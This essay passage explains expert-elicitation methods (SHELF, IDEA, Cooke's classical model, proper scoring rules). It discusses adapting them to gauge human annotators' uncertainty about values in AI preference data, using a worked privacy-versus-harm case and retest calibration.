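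Chips are easy to understand, but people tend to spread them too evenly, so the choice of bins affects the answer. O'Hagan asked participants in one course how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. Those given a single bin for "less than 60" assigned it an average probability of 0.077. For others, he split that bin in two, and their probabilities for the two parts added up to 0.104. The sample was small, but the difference was in the direction he expected. He also warns that people arrange chips to make a nice shape, and SHELF's guidance recommends quantiles instead.

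### Tests against known answers

Most studies can only check whether a range contains the true value. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, wanted to know whether the whole distribution was right, so they controlled what people knew. They describe the design in *Supplementary material 2* and the results in *Supplementary material 3*, both appendices to their full report.

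The 72 participants were students, 53 of them in nursing, midwifery or medicine. Each ran a simulated clinic, choosing one of two pills every day and seeing how many patients recovered. They then gave a distribution for the share of the whole population that would recover on the better pill. Since participants had no other information about the pills, the researchers could calculate what distribution the evidence justified. Every participant used both quartiles and chips, each once with sparse evidence and once with rich evidence.

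The table gives the average ratio of the spread people stated to the spread they should have stated. A perfect score is 1.

| Evidence | Quartiles | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days, with a recovery rate that varied from day to day | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 25 days, with a constant recovery rate | 4.7 | 3.7 |

People were too sure when they knew little and far too unsure when they knew a lot. Bojke and colleagues conclude that the two formats are equally suitable for health-care decisions, with some preference for chips. The difference between the formats is small compared with the error they share. Students with no facilitator to challenge them may do worse than experts in a workshop. Still, developers should hesitate to treat an annotator's wide range as proof that she is very unsure, particularly on questions about values, where nobody can calculate the spread she should have given.

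Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, tested a complete protocol with three specialists who were helping to plan a clinical trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. The specialists also answered ten questions whose answers the researchers knew, first alone and then together in a SHELF session. The researchers compared the SHELF distributions with two averages of the individual distributions. One weighted the specialists equally, and the other used Cooke's classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers.

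| | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Cooke's weights | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

SHELF did best on the two scores that take the whole distribution into account, and Williams and colleagues rank it first, but three experts and ten questions provide only weak evidence. SHELF had an advantage because its answers were the experts' second attempt, while the averages used their first. It also had a disadvantage because the experts had made their private judgements at home without a facilitator and arrived unsure of what some of the quantities meant. SHELF's distributions tended to be narrower than the averages, and Williams and colleagues cannot say whether this reflected knowledge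 or overconfidence.

The main test of IDEA is a larger study, in which Hanea and colleagues used it in a forecasting tournament that began in 2011. The questions included whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before April 2013. Over four years, 150 participants answered at least one of the 155 questions in both rounds. Most participants' forecasts were more accurate on average after the discussion. But no group answered twice without a discussion, so answering a second time may have been enough to improve accuracy. Participants who commented more and shared more sources were also more accurate, perhaps because discussion helped them, or perhaps because keen people forecast better and also talk more.

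These studies support using a protocol but do not show which is best. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, know of no comparison large enough to settle which protocol is best. Their advice covers only matters of fact and explicitly excludes value judgements.

### A session about privacy

Suppose a developer wants to know how much weight an assistant should give to privacy when breaking a confidence could prevent harm. IDEA is a better starting point than SHELF here because SHELF relies on the idea of a rational impartial observer. On a question of fact, that observer weighs the evidence without taking sides, but in this case impartiality is part of what people disagree about. Tom may think that a counsellor owes more to a client than to a stranger, and the group would have to decide whether the observer shares that view before considering how the observer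 would weigh anything else.

"Privacy should count for 30%" has no clear meaning, so the facilitator needs a case. A man tells an AI counselling service, in confidence, things that suggest he may seriously injure his brother. The service can warn the brother, which would certainly prevent the injury but would reveal what the man said. How likely must the injury be before the service should warn him?

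The answer implies a weight. Let V be the value of keeping the confidence, H the value of preventing the injury, and p the chance that the injury will happen. On average, a warning gains pH and costs V, so it is worthwhile when

pH > V, or p > V/H.

Someone who sets the threshold at 20% values keeping this confidence a fifth as much as preventing the injury. That weight applies only to this case, and the developer would need other cases, about medical records or a teenager's messages, before drawing any conclusions about privacy in general. Some people will not trade one against the other at all, so the form also needs boxes for "never warn", "always warn" and "I cannot compare these".

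The session could go as follows.

1. **Brief.** A few days earlier, the facilitator sends six to eight participants a short document. It covers the law on such warnings, how well anyone can predict violence, and whether people stop confiding in services that report them. It also gives the best arguments on each side, written by people who believe them.
2. **Practice.** Participants estimate the share of British households that own a pet, using the lowest, highest and best questions, and then learn the answer.
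3. **First private answers.** Participants read the case and answer four questions. "Think of the reasons for warning the brother early. What is the lowest threshold you could see yourself accepting?" "Think of the reasons for keeping the confidence. What is the highest?" "What is your best answer?" "If we ask you again next month, how likely is it that your best answer will lie between your lowest and highest?" Ruth writes 5%, 40%, 15% and 80%. Everyone adds a sentence of explanation.
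4. **Discussion.** The facilitator reads out the explanations without names or numbers. Omar has written that men who fear exposure will stop seeking help, so more brothers will get hurt. That is a claim about facts, and the group checks it against the brief. Leila has written that the brother never agreed to bear the risk. That is a claim about values, and the facilitator asks for the best reply to it, including from people who agree with her.
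5. **Second private answers.** Participants answer the four questions again without seeing each other's screens. Anyone who has changed an answer says whether the cause was a new fact, a new consideration, a misreading of the case or a wish to be closer to the others. Ruth moves her best answer to 25% and narrows her range to between 15% and 35%. She ticks "new fact", because she had not thought about men avoiding the service.
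6. **Follow-up.** A month later, each participant gets the same case again, privately, among several others.

| Step in IDEA | For the privacy question | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit a varied group | Needs altering | For facts, variety brings in more knowledge. Here it also decides whose values count. |
| Define the quantity exactly | Carries over unchanged | A vague question is at least as harmful here. |
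| Share the evidence | Needs altering | The brief must include arguments, and a one-sided choice of them would steer the result. |
| Practise on questions with known answers | Loses most of its point | Practice teaches the format but cannot show Ruth whether her ranges about values are too narrow. |
| Ask for lowest, highest and best, in that order | Carries over unchanged | People still need to consider both sides before settling on a number. |
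| Ask how likely the range is to contain the truth | Needs altering | Next month's answer replaces the truth. |
| Collect the first answers privately | Carries over unchanged | People can defer to others about values too. |
| Show everyone's estimates and discuss them | Needs altering | Participants hear reasons but do not see numbers. |
| Collect the second answers anonymously | Carries over unchanged | Nobody has to defend a change of mind in public. |
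| Average the answers to get closer to the truth | Loses its point | There is no agreed true threshold for individual errors to cancel out around. |

Developers may still want to combine the thresholds, but that means deciding how to treat people who disagree, which they can't settle with a formula for reducing error.

Such sessions take a lot of time. Hanea, Hemming and Nane cite advice that 20 questions a day is reasonable for IDEA. At that rate, the 40,476 comparisons in HelpSteer3 would take more than 2,000 days of group sessions. Developers could hold sessions for a few recurring conflicts, such as privacy against safety, and use the results when they write guidelines for annotators. They could also ask separately for a lowest, highest and best answer on an ordinary form, which takes much less time.

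### Informing people or making them conform

Ruth's threshold rose from 15% to 25%. If she moved because she learned that men might avoid the service, her second answer probably expresses her values better than her first. She may also have sensed that most of the group was more protective of privacy than she was, and moved to fit in. Either reason would produce the same change in the data, and her own explanation is weak evidence, since few people will tick "a wish to be closer to the others" as their reason for moving.

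The health-research experiments suggest that other people's answers can strongly influence a person's own. After the students had given a distribution, the researchers showed them an invented summary that supposedly came from six other participants and contained no reasons. When the invented group roughly agreed with the student, 5 of 25 students revised their answers. When it disagreed but was as unsure as the student, 13 of 24 did, and when it disagreed and was surer, 14 of 23 did. In another experiment, students saw answers from three invented individuals whose average differed from their own answer. When the three agreed with each other, 18 of 34 students revised, compared with 9 of 38 when the three were far apart.

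These students may have been sensible. Someone who has watched a simulated clinic for 25 days can reasonably suppose that six others saw different patients or kept better count. But Bojke and colleagues found no sign that the students who revised their answers had started out less accurate. Delphi would improve a group's answer more reliably if the least accurate members revised the most, so this result casts some doubt on the value of its repeated rounds.

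In Ruth's case, it is less clear that other people's numbers are evidence. If there is a correct view about privacy, she has some reason to doubt her own when six thoughtful people disagree with her. If her answer is about what she would conclude on reflection, she can learn little from their thresholds, though she may learn a lot from their reasons. This is why the adapted session hides the numbers, although participants can still count how many people speak for each side.

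A developer could measure the difference by randomly assigning people to four groups. Everyone would answer the privacy question twice. In between, one group would see nothing new, one would see other people's thresholds, one would read other people's reasons, and one would see both. The first group would be the control that the IDEA tournament lacked. The developer would need about 90 people per group, or 360 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share who revise their answers. The reasons should be in writing, because people who talk to each other influence each other's answers and can't be counted as separate observations.

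Asking everyone again a month later would also help, because a change made to please the group should fade once the group has gone, while a fact that Ruth has learned should still matter to her. But people can also adopt a group's opinion permanently, so a lasting change doesn't prove that reasons persuaded her. It would be stronger evidence if written reasons alone moved people about as far as reasons and numbers together.

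Discussion may also reduce the uncertainty the developer wants to record. In the forecasting tournament, participants' ranges became narrower after the discussion. More active participants did not have reliably narrower ranges, and Hanea and colleagues speculate that just seeing other people's ranges made participants surer. There was little sign that participants with narrower ranges were more accurate. If the same thing happens with values, a developer who keeps only the second answers will conclude that people have few doubts about privacy. Ruth's original range of 5% to 40% should therefore stay in the dataset beside the later one.

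## Weighting experts by their calibration

Organisers who use IDEA usually give everyone's final answer the same weight. The classical model, which Williams and colleagues compared with SHELF, gives more weight to people who have shown they can judge their own uncertainty. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed it in the late 1980s, and researchers have since used it to study nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions, food poisoning and melting ice sheets. If the weights do improve the result, developers could adapt the model to decide which annotators' stated confidence to trust.

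### Questions with known answers

Besides the study's own questions, each expert answers about ten calibration questions whose true answers the researchers know or will soon learn. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food poisoning at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2016, inspectors tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef for Salmonella and found 200 positive, and 48 experts had to estimate that number.

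The calibration questions should come from the experts' own field. In 1988, Cooke, Max Mendel and Wim Thijs found that experienced experts did much better than inexperienced ones on questions within their field but only about as well on questions outside it, so a general-knowledge quiz would not have revealed this difference.

For each question, the expert gives her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible answers into four bins. If her probabilities are right, 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the highest. Over ten questions, the expected counts are 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5.

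### The accuracy score

Suppose Ines, a food scientist, answers ten calibration questions. One true answer falls in her lowest bin, four fall in each of the middle bins, and one falls in the highest. The researchers compare the observed shares, s = (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1), with the expected shares, p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). They measure the difference by the relative information, which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they move apart:

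I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where Σ means adding up the four bins. For Ines, this is 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.044. The researchers multiply it by 2N, where N is the number of questions, and get 20 × 0.044 = 0.89.

If Ines's probabilities were right and the questions were independent of each other, this number would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes how large such differences tend to be by chance. Her *statistical accuracy* is the probability, under that distribution, of a difference at least as large as hers. This probability, called a p-value, is 0.83 for Ines.

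| True answers in the four bins | 2N × I(s, p) | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.01 | 0.002 |
| 0, 10, 0, 0 | 15.97 | 0.001 |

The expert in the fourth row was supposed to be 90% sure of each range, but six of the ten true answers fell outside the ranges. The ranges of the expert in the last row contained all ten answers, but she still has the lowest score because her median was too high on every question.

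Ines's score of 0.83 is the highest anyone can get with ten questions, because a perfect score would require half an answer to fall in a bin. It does not mean that she has an 83% chance of being well calibrated. Small differences between scores mean little. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, acknowledges that ten questions can reveal only large differences between experts, but defends using ten as a compromise that doesn't take up too much of their time.

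### From scores to weights

An expert can protect her accuracy score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores how informative her answers are. For each question, the researchers take the interval from the lowest to the highest value that anyone on the panel gave, stretch it to include the true answer if necessary, and usually add 10% at each end. They then measure how much more concentrated the expert's distribution is than one spread evenly over that interval:

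information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the share of the interval that bin i covers. Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 120 and Ines answers 30, 60 and 90. Each of her bins covers a quarter of it, so her information score is 2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.25) + 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.25) = 0.37. Her colleague Karl answers 45, 60 and 75. His range is half as wide, and he scores 0.95.

The researchers average these scores over the calibration questions and multiply the average by the accuracy score. An expert's weight is her result divided by the sum of the whole panel's results. In the table below, a third expert, Bea, gives ranges as narrow as Karl's, but hers contain the true answer less often.

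| | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight with no cut-off | Weight with a cut-off at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.828 | 0.368 | 0.305 | 75.7% | 76% |
| Karl | 0.101 | 0.951 | 0.096 | 23.9% | 24% |
| Bea | 0.002 | 0.951 | 0.002 | 0.4% | 0% |

In the last column, anyone whose accuracy is below 0.05 gets no weight. Suppose the study is about an outbreak, and Ines, Karl and Bea put the chance of more than 500 cases at 20%, 60% and 90%. With the cut-off, the combined probability is 0.76 × 0.2 + 0.24 × 0.6, or about 30%, compared with 57% if all three had equal weights.

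Accuracy affects the product of the two scores much more than information does. Cooke reports that information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of less than three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so information mainly separates experts who are about equally accurate.

Researchers can fix the cut-off in advance, typically at 0.05 or 0.01, or try every possible cut-off and keep the one whose combined distribution scores best on the calibration questions. This "optimised" version often gives weight to only one or two experts. In another version, the weights change from question to question, so an expert who gives a wide range on one question counts for less on that question.

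### Scores that reward honesty

If experts know how the researchers will score them, they might adjust their answers to get a better score. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if a person can get her best expected score only by stating what she really believes.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%, and her penalty is the distance between the probability she states, r, and the outcome, which is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. Her expected penalty is 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r, which simplifies to 0.7 − 0.4r. This is lowest when r is 1, so she should claim to be certain of rain. If the penalty is the distance squared, her expected penalty is 0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r², which is lowest when r is 0.7, so she should report the 70% she believes. The squared penalty is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used. Penalties that are lowest in expectation when people report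 their true beliefs are called proper, and the logarithmic penalty that developers use to fit reward models is another example.

Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, argue that a scoring rule that rewards honesty does not necessarily reward quality. Someone who gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 coin tosses gets the same total Brier score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence that the 50% was wrong.

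In their other example, two forecasters each make 1,000 rain forecasts, spread evenly over ten probabilities from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. It rains on 1% of the days when the second gives a probability below 50%, and on 99% of the days when he gives one above 50%. His probabilities are badly wrong, but he gets a better Brier score than the first forecaster, 0.18 against 0.34 (lower is better). Nane and Cooke take this as a failure of the score.

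That depends on what the forecasts are for. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50% would make the wrong choice on 25% of days with the first forecaster and 1% with the second. But someone deciding how high to build a dam needs the probabilities themselves to be right, as do many users of the classical model.

The classical model avoids the coin-toss problem by scoring an expert's answers as a set, which is also why it needs a cut-off. Without one, an expert could keep raising her information score by narrowing her ranges, because her accuracy score would shrink but never reach zero. With a cut-off, she gets zero weight once her accuracy score falls below it. Nane and Cooke explain that the product of accuracy and information is proper only with a cut-off, though the theory does not determine where to set it.

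Even then, the guarantee holds only in the long run, as the number of questions grows. Suppose Ines's beliefs follow bell curves, she judges her own uncertainty perfectly, and her honest ranges have an information score of 0.37. With ten questions and a cut-off at 0.05, her accuracy would average about 0.44 and the product about 0.16. If she made every range a fifth narrower, her accuracy would fall to 0.37, but her information would rise to 0.55 and the product to 0.20. So she would gain about 25% by slightly overstating her certainty. If she instead halved her ranges, the product would fall to 0.11.

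Experts gain less from exaggerating when their ranges are already narrow compared with the rest of the panel's, and few people know their own calibration well enough to take advantage of this. Still, ten questions discourage only large exaggerations.

### How well calibrated experts are

Most experts do badly on these tests, usually because they are overconfident. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, collected 33 studies that organisations such as the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency had commissioned since 2006. Of the 320 experts who took part, 227 had an accuracy score below 0.05, and half scored below 0.005.

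The share who fail also depends on the test. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger set of 49 studies with 530 experts, only 27% of whom scored above 0.05 on the standard test. On two other common tests, which give less weight to answers far out in the tails, 58% and 62% did. Those tests penalize overconfidence less, so their higher pass rates are weak evidence that the experts are well calibrated.

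Experts also make the same mistakes as each other. Nane and Cooke looked at where the true answers to 16 calibration questions fell within the distributions given by 20 experts on ice sheets. Differences between the questions explained 55% of the variation, and differences between the experts explained less than 2%. On one question, the true answer was at or above the 95th percentile for 18 of the 20 experts. Reweighting the experts can do little to correct an error that nearly all of them share.

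### Testing the weights on new questions

The easiest way to test the weights is on the same calibration questions used to calculate them, but this test is too easy to pass because experts who happened to do well on those questions get more weight. In 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the performance-weighted combination of the experts' answers scored better on this test than the equally weighted one.

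Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and scored the combination on the question he had removed. Performance weighting scored better in 9 of the 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, it would do at least that well about one time in five. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng applied the same test to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weighting, but the advantage was no longer significant when they extended the test to 40 studies.

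Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time biases the test against performance weighting. Suppose one expert always gives heads a probability of 0.8, another always gives it 0.2, and a coin lands heads five times and tails five times. The experts do equally well over the ten tosses, so they get equal weights, and the combined probability of tails is 0.5. But if the researchers remove one of the tails, the first expert looks four times as good on the remaining nine tosses, so the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. The combined probability of tails falls to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the researchers score it on the tail they removed. Removing a head lowers the combined probability of heads in the same way, so performance weighting scores worse than equal weighting on every removed toss.

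This bias exists, but the example makes it look as large as possible because its two experts are evenly matched. When one expert is far better than the others, removing a single question barely changes the weights.

Colson and Cooke instead set the weights with 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose the eight that set the weights, and they averaged the results over all 45. Performance weighting had the higher combined score in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, the chance of at least 26 wins would be about 0.001.

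Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies, including the original 33, and performance weighting won in 42. The probability of that happening by chance is less than one in five million. The second total includes the first, so the two are not independent confirmations. Together they imply that performance weighting won in all 16 added studies, unless the new analysis changed some of the earlier results.

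Performance weighting scores better in these comparisons because its distributions are narrower, though it is somewhat less accurate. In the 49 studies, its accuracy score on the test questions averaged 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting and the 0.5 that a perfectly accurate expert would average. In Colson and Cooke's studies, its distributions were about twice as informative, which corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% ranges. Multiplying the two effects gives 0.43/0.54 × 2 ≈ 1.6, close to the typical ratio of combined scores in the 49 studies, which was 1.63.

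The test questions may not measure the lost accuracy well. With ten calibration questions, each test uses only two. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time would capture both answers 81% of the time, and one whose ranges contain it only 75% of the time would still capture both 56% of the time. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that such small tests are weak, but argue that this affects both methods equally. That is true of the accuracy scores, but when accuracy is hard to measure, information has more influence on the product, which favours whichever method gives narrower distributions. The results are good evidence that performance weighting makes ranges much narrower, but weaker evidence that the narrower ranges are as trustworthy as the wide ones.

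Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differ consistently in accuracy or only by luck. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, which removes any lasting difference between people, and repeated this 1,000 times per study. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of the panels may have had no lasting differences, in which case the weights for those panels would reflect only chance.

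### Reliance on one very good expert

The benefit depends heavily on having someone on the panel who is well calibrated. Cooke and colleagues found that in studies where performance weighting gave all the weight to the best expert, its combined score on new questions was typically 2.0 times that of equal weighting, compared with 1.4 times in the other studies. The ratio was 2.1 where the best expert's accuracy score was above 0.5, and 1.2 where it was lower.

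In the worst case among Colson and Cooke's studies, the San Diego panel, the best expert had an accuracy score of just 0.03. Performance weighting did worse than equal weighting on that panel no matter how many questions the researchers used to set the weights, even though it had looked better on the questions used to set them.

Even with a good panel, researchers may not be able to tell who the best expert is. In the ice-sheet study, there are 560 ways to choose 13 of the 16 calibration questions. Across these, eight of the 20 experts received weight at least once. For seven of the eight, the weight ranged from 0 (no influence) to 1 (sole influence), depending on which three questions the researchers left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests validate the method in general, not the particular weights in any one study.

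A fixed cut-off reduces this problem by keeping more experts. Rongen and colleagues report that it often performs almost as well as the optimised version, and that analysts tend to prefer the larger group in those cases.

### Better single guesses

Asking experts for distributions can also improve single best guesses. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of getting one number from a panel. The first is to average the experts' medians, which many people do without thinking. The other two combine the full distributions, weighting experts either equally or by performance, and take the median of the result.

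Across 570 predictions, the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times as large as that from the equally weighted combination and 1.65 times as large as that from the performance-weighted one. Cooke and colleagues describe these as improvements of 46% and 65%. Relative to averaging medians, the two combinations reduced the error by 32% and 39%, since 1/1.46 is 0.68 and 1/1.65 is 0.61.

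On the Salmonella question, for example, the average of the 48 experts' medians was 533 positive samples, but the medians of both combined distributions were close to the true answer of 200. A few very high guesses can raise an average a lot. In a combined distribution, they add some probability to high values but hardly move the median.

The median of the 48 best guesses would also have been little affected by a few wild ones, and it does not require anyone to state a range. Cooke and colleagues do not include it in their comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 46% comes from the ranges and how much from using a median instead of an average.

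The extra gain from performance weighting has better support. The weights behind the 65% figure were set on the same questions they were used to predict, but Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues had already tested performance weights on questions not used to set them. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million comparisons. These comparisons overlap heavily because they come from splitting 62 studies in every possible way.

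### New scoring rules and very large errors

The standard accuracy score uses only the bin that each true answer falls in, so an expert whose range just misses the truth gets the same score as one whose range is wrong by a factor of a thousand. With this score, researchers do not need to guess the shape of an expert's distribution between and beyond her three numbers, but they lose information that could help when there are only ten questions.

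Nane and Cooke tried a score based on exactly where in an expert's distribution the true answer falls. It works for a single question and does not rely on the chi-squared approximation, which is poor for ten questions. But it does not distinguish an expert who always guesses too high from one whose errors go both ways. Experts whose medians are close to the truth also score best, however wide their ranges are. Rongen and colleagues advise against using it because experts could improve their scores by pretending to be less sure than they are.

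Rongen and colleagues compared this score with the standard one and three others on the 49 studies. By every score except the new one, performance weighting gave more accurate distributions than equal weighting. The advantage was smaller when they set the weights with one measure and checked them with another. Equal weighting averaged 0.32 on the standard measure. Optimised weights averaged 0.55 when based on that same measure, but only 0.39 when based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a common alternative. Some of the apparent advantage therefore comes from choosing experts and judging them by the same measure. In all these comparisons, they also used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. Rongen and colleagues recommend keeping the standard score until there is more evidence for an alternative.

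The errors in experts' best guesses are fat-tailed, meaning that a few are so large that they dominate any average. Nane and Cooke measured each error as a share of the true answer. For one expert, the average was over a million, which is possible because the measure becomes very large when the true answer is close to zero. Errors were also fat-tailed when the experts' distributions were combined. In the typical study, the median of the equally weighted combination missed by an average of 84% of the true answer, but the mean across all studies was 364%. The figures were 60% and 190% for the version of performance weighting that adjusts the weights to each question and optimises the cut-off.

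Choosing the expert with the best guesses would reduce these errors further, to 54% in the typical study and a mean of 94%. But the best guessers are often badly overconfident, and half of them had an accuracy score of 0.02 or less. Across all the experts, good guesses and good ranges had a weak rank correlation of about 0.25. These seem to be different skills, so developers would have to decide which one they need before weighting the experts.

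### Evidence from outside the method's developers

Cooke is an author of most of the studies that support the classical model, including all the recent ones described here. The data are public, so anyone can check the results, but outsiders who wrote their own software have sometimes got different answers. Colson and Cooke attribute this to the outsiders' programs, which do not match the model's official software. They also found and corrected some errors in Eggstaff's program, which they had used themselves. A large test by people with no stake in the method would be valuable.

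In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues analysed the answers of 58 experts who had used the IDEA protocol to predict conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey of a reef would find. The experts worked in eight groups and answered 13 questions. The researchers found that weighting experts by their performance could improve on weighting them equally, but that an improvement wasn't guaranteed in advance.

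They think the main benefit of calibration questions is that researchers can check which combination best represents the uncertainty, even if it is the equally weighted one. An earlier analysis of the same experts supports this view. Some individuals did better than their group's average, but nobody could have identified them by their credentials.

Checking experts' calibration is difficult. Writing good calibration questions requires detailed knowledge of the field, and Cooke and colleagues consider it even harder to find analysts who can carry out the method and explain it to the people paying for it. Developers who ask annotators about matters of fact, such as whether a medical reply is correct, could write such questions and combine the annotators' answers twice, once with equal weights and once with weights based on performance. Equal weights are the safer default unless performance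 weights do better on questions that weren't used to set them.

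## Calibration when there is no true answer

Cooke's method needs questions whose answers researchers can look up, such as how many samples of ground beef contained Salmonella, but nobody can look up which reply about the dying father is right. The decision analyst Simon French argues in *Why preference elicitation is not expert judgement* that the problem is more serious than the lack of an answer to check against.

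### French's argument

An analysis of a risky decision, such as whether to build a flood wall, covers what might happen and how much it would matter. The first part is scientific, for example how often the river will flood. The second is about values, for example whether residents would accept a wet cellar every ten years to keep their view. French assigns the science to experts and the values to stakeholders, the people with an interest in the decision. He wants evidence used rationally in the first part, and democracy and fairness in the second.

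French gives several reasons for the division. Stakeholders disagree about values far more widely than experts disagree about what will happen. The mathematics of rational decisions also describes one person, and nothing extends it to a democratic group. He cites Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Finally, he considers it paternalistic to ask experts for preferences when a decision affects a whole society. Western governments did something similar when they decided which risks were "acceptable", and from the 1970s the public lost confidence in them. Asking experts to predict a public vote would repeat the mistake. He would rather combine several kinds of consultation, such as workshops, citizens' juries and opinion polls, although he thinks each is questionable alone.

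French (2024) adds in *Whose Judgement?* that elicitation often constructs preferences, because people have to apply their broad values to the issue in front of them. He also argues that the right people to ask may differ between statistical, risk and decision analyses.

COST Action IS1304, a European network on expert judgement, leaves more room for experts. It suggests relying on them when nobody can consult the people concerned, such as future generations. French is one of the people listed on the network's page on the topic.

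French's points about disagreement and groups apply to annotators too, but they concern how to combine people's values and do not address whether one person can judge her own uncertainty. His division between science and values is less clear-cut here. When Ruth says there is an 80% chance that she will give the same answer next month, her answer expresses her values, but the 80% is a forecast of an event, so developers can score it as they would a forecast of rain. What a good score means depends on which later event they use as the reference answer.

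### The same answer next month

The easiest reference answer to collect is the person's own answer to the same question later. Comparing her confidence with it shows how well she predicts whether her answer will stay the same, and there is some reason to think people can do this. *Confidence in Personal Preferences* (Koriat, 2013) proposes that someone making a choice brings to mind a small sample of considerations and feels confident if most of them favor the same option. If so, her confidence reflects how likely she is to choose that option again. Koriat and Adiv (2012) applied this account to social beliefs by having people accept or reject the same statements six times.

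Suppose Vera compares 20 pairs of replies and says that each choice has a 90% chance of being the same next month. She would expect to repeat 18 choices, but repeats only 14. If the 90% was right and the choices were independent, the probability of exactly k repeats is

P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k choices out of 20. Adding this up from k = 0 to k = 14 gives 0.011, or about 1%. Vera was probably too sure of herself.

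This result is not decisive. Among 1,000 annotators who correctly put their rate at 90%, about 11 would do as badly as Vera. The test also misses most moderate errors, because an annotator who says 90% when her true rate is 80% has only a 20% chance of repeating 14 or fewer answers. And answers to related questions are not independent. Suppose the 20 pairs cover four themes, and an annotator has a separate 10% chance of changing her mind about each theme, which reverses all five of its answers. Each answer still has a 90% chance of being repeated, but the chance of 14 or fewer repeats rises to 5%.

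A larger problem appears when we compare Vera with other people. Walter always picks the more honest reply and has never asked himself why. Jon chooses by tossing a coin. Ruth thinks hard about each pair and knows she often wavers. The last column gives their average Brier penalties, which are lower for better forecasts.

| | Stated chance of repeating each choice | Choices repeated | Average penalty |
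|---|---|---|---|
| Walter | 100% | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| Ruth | 70% | 14 of 20 | 0.21 |
| Vera | 90% | 14 of 20 | 0.25 |
| Jon | 50% | 10 of 20 | 0.25 |

Walter, Ruth and Jon are all perfectly calibrated. Walter gets the best possible score because he is a dogmatist, and Jon is calibrated without having consulted his values. The score distinguishes Ruth from Vera, who is just as changeable but does not know it. It cannot show that Walter understands his values better than Ruth understands hers.

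Koriat (2008) found that people were more confident in general-knowledge answers that many others also gave. On questions that most people got wrong, the more confident answers were less likely to be correct. People also repeated the popular answers more consistently. Someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia could therefore be confident and give the same answer at every monthly retest. Checking an atlas would reveal the mistake, but people have no such reference for checking answers about their own values.

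Annotators can also game the retest by following a rule such as "always pick the shorter reply", which works even if developers hide the repeated pairs among new ones.

### When repetition counts as effort

Some researchers want to use retests to decide which annotators are working carefully. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues explain why the usual method, comparing an annotator's answers with an expert's, works badly for preferences. Let η be the share of pairs that the annotator considers carefully, with a random pick on the rest. Let p be the probability that a careful annotator prefers reply A, and pₑ the probability that the expert does. The chance that the two agree is

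1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(pₑ − 1/2).

If p and pₑ are both 0.6, a completely careful annotator agrees with the expert 52% of the time, and one who answers at random agrees 50% of the time. On three of the four datasets examined, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked answers per annotator to reliably tell good work from bad. A company that could afford that much checking might as well have the experts do the annotation.

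Their alternative is to show annotators some pairs twice. The chance of two matching answers is then

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

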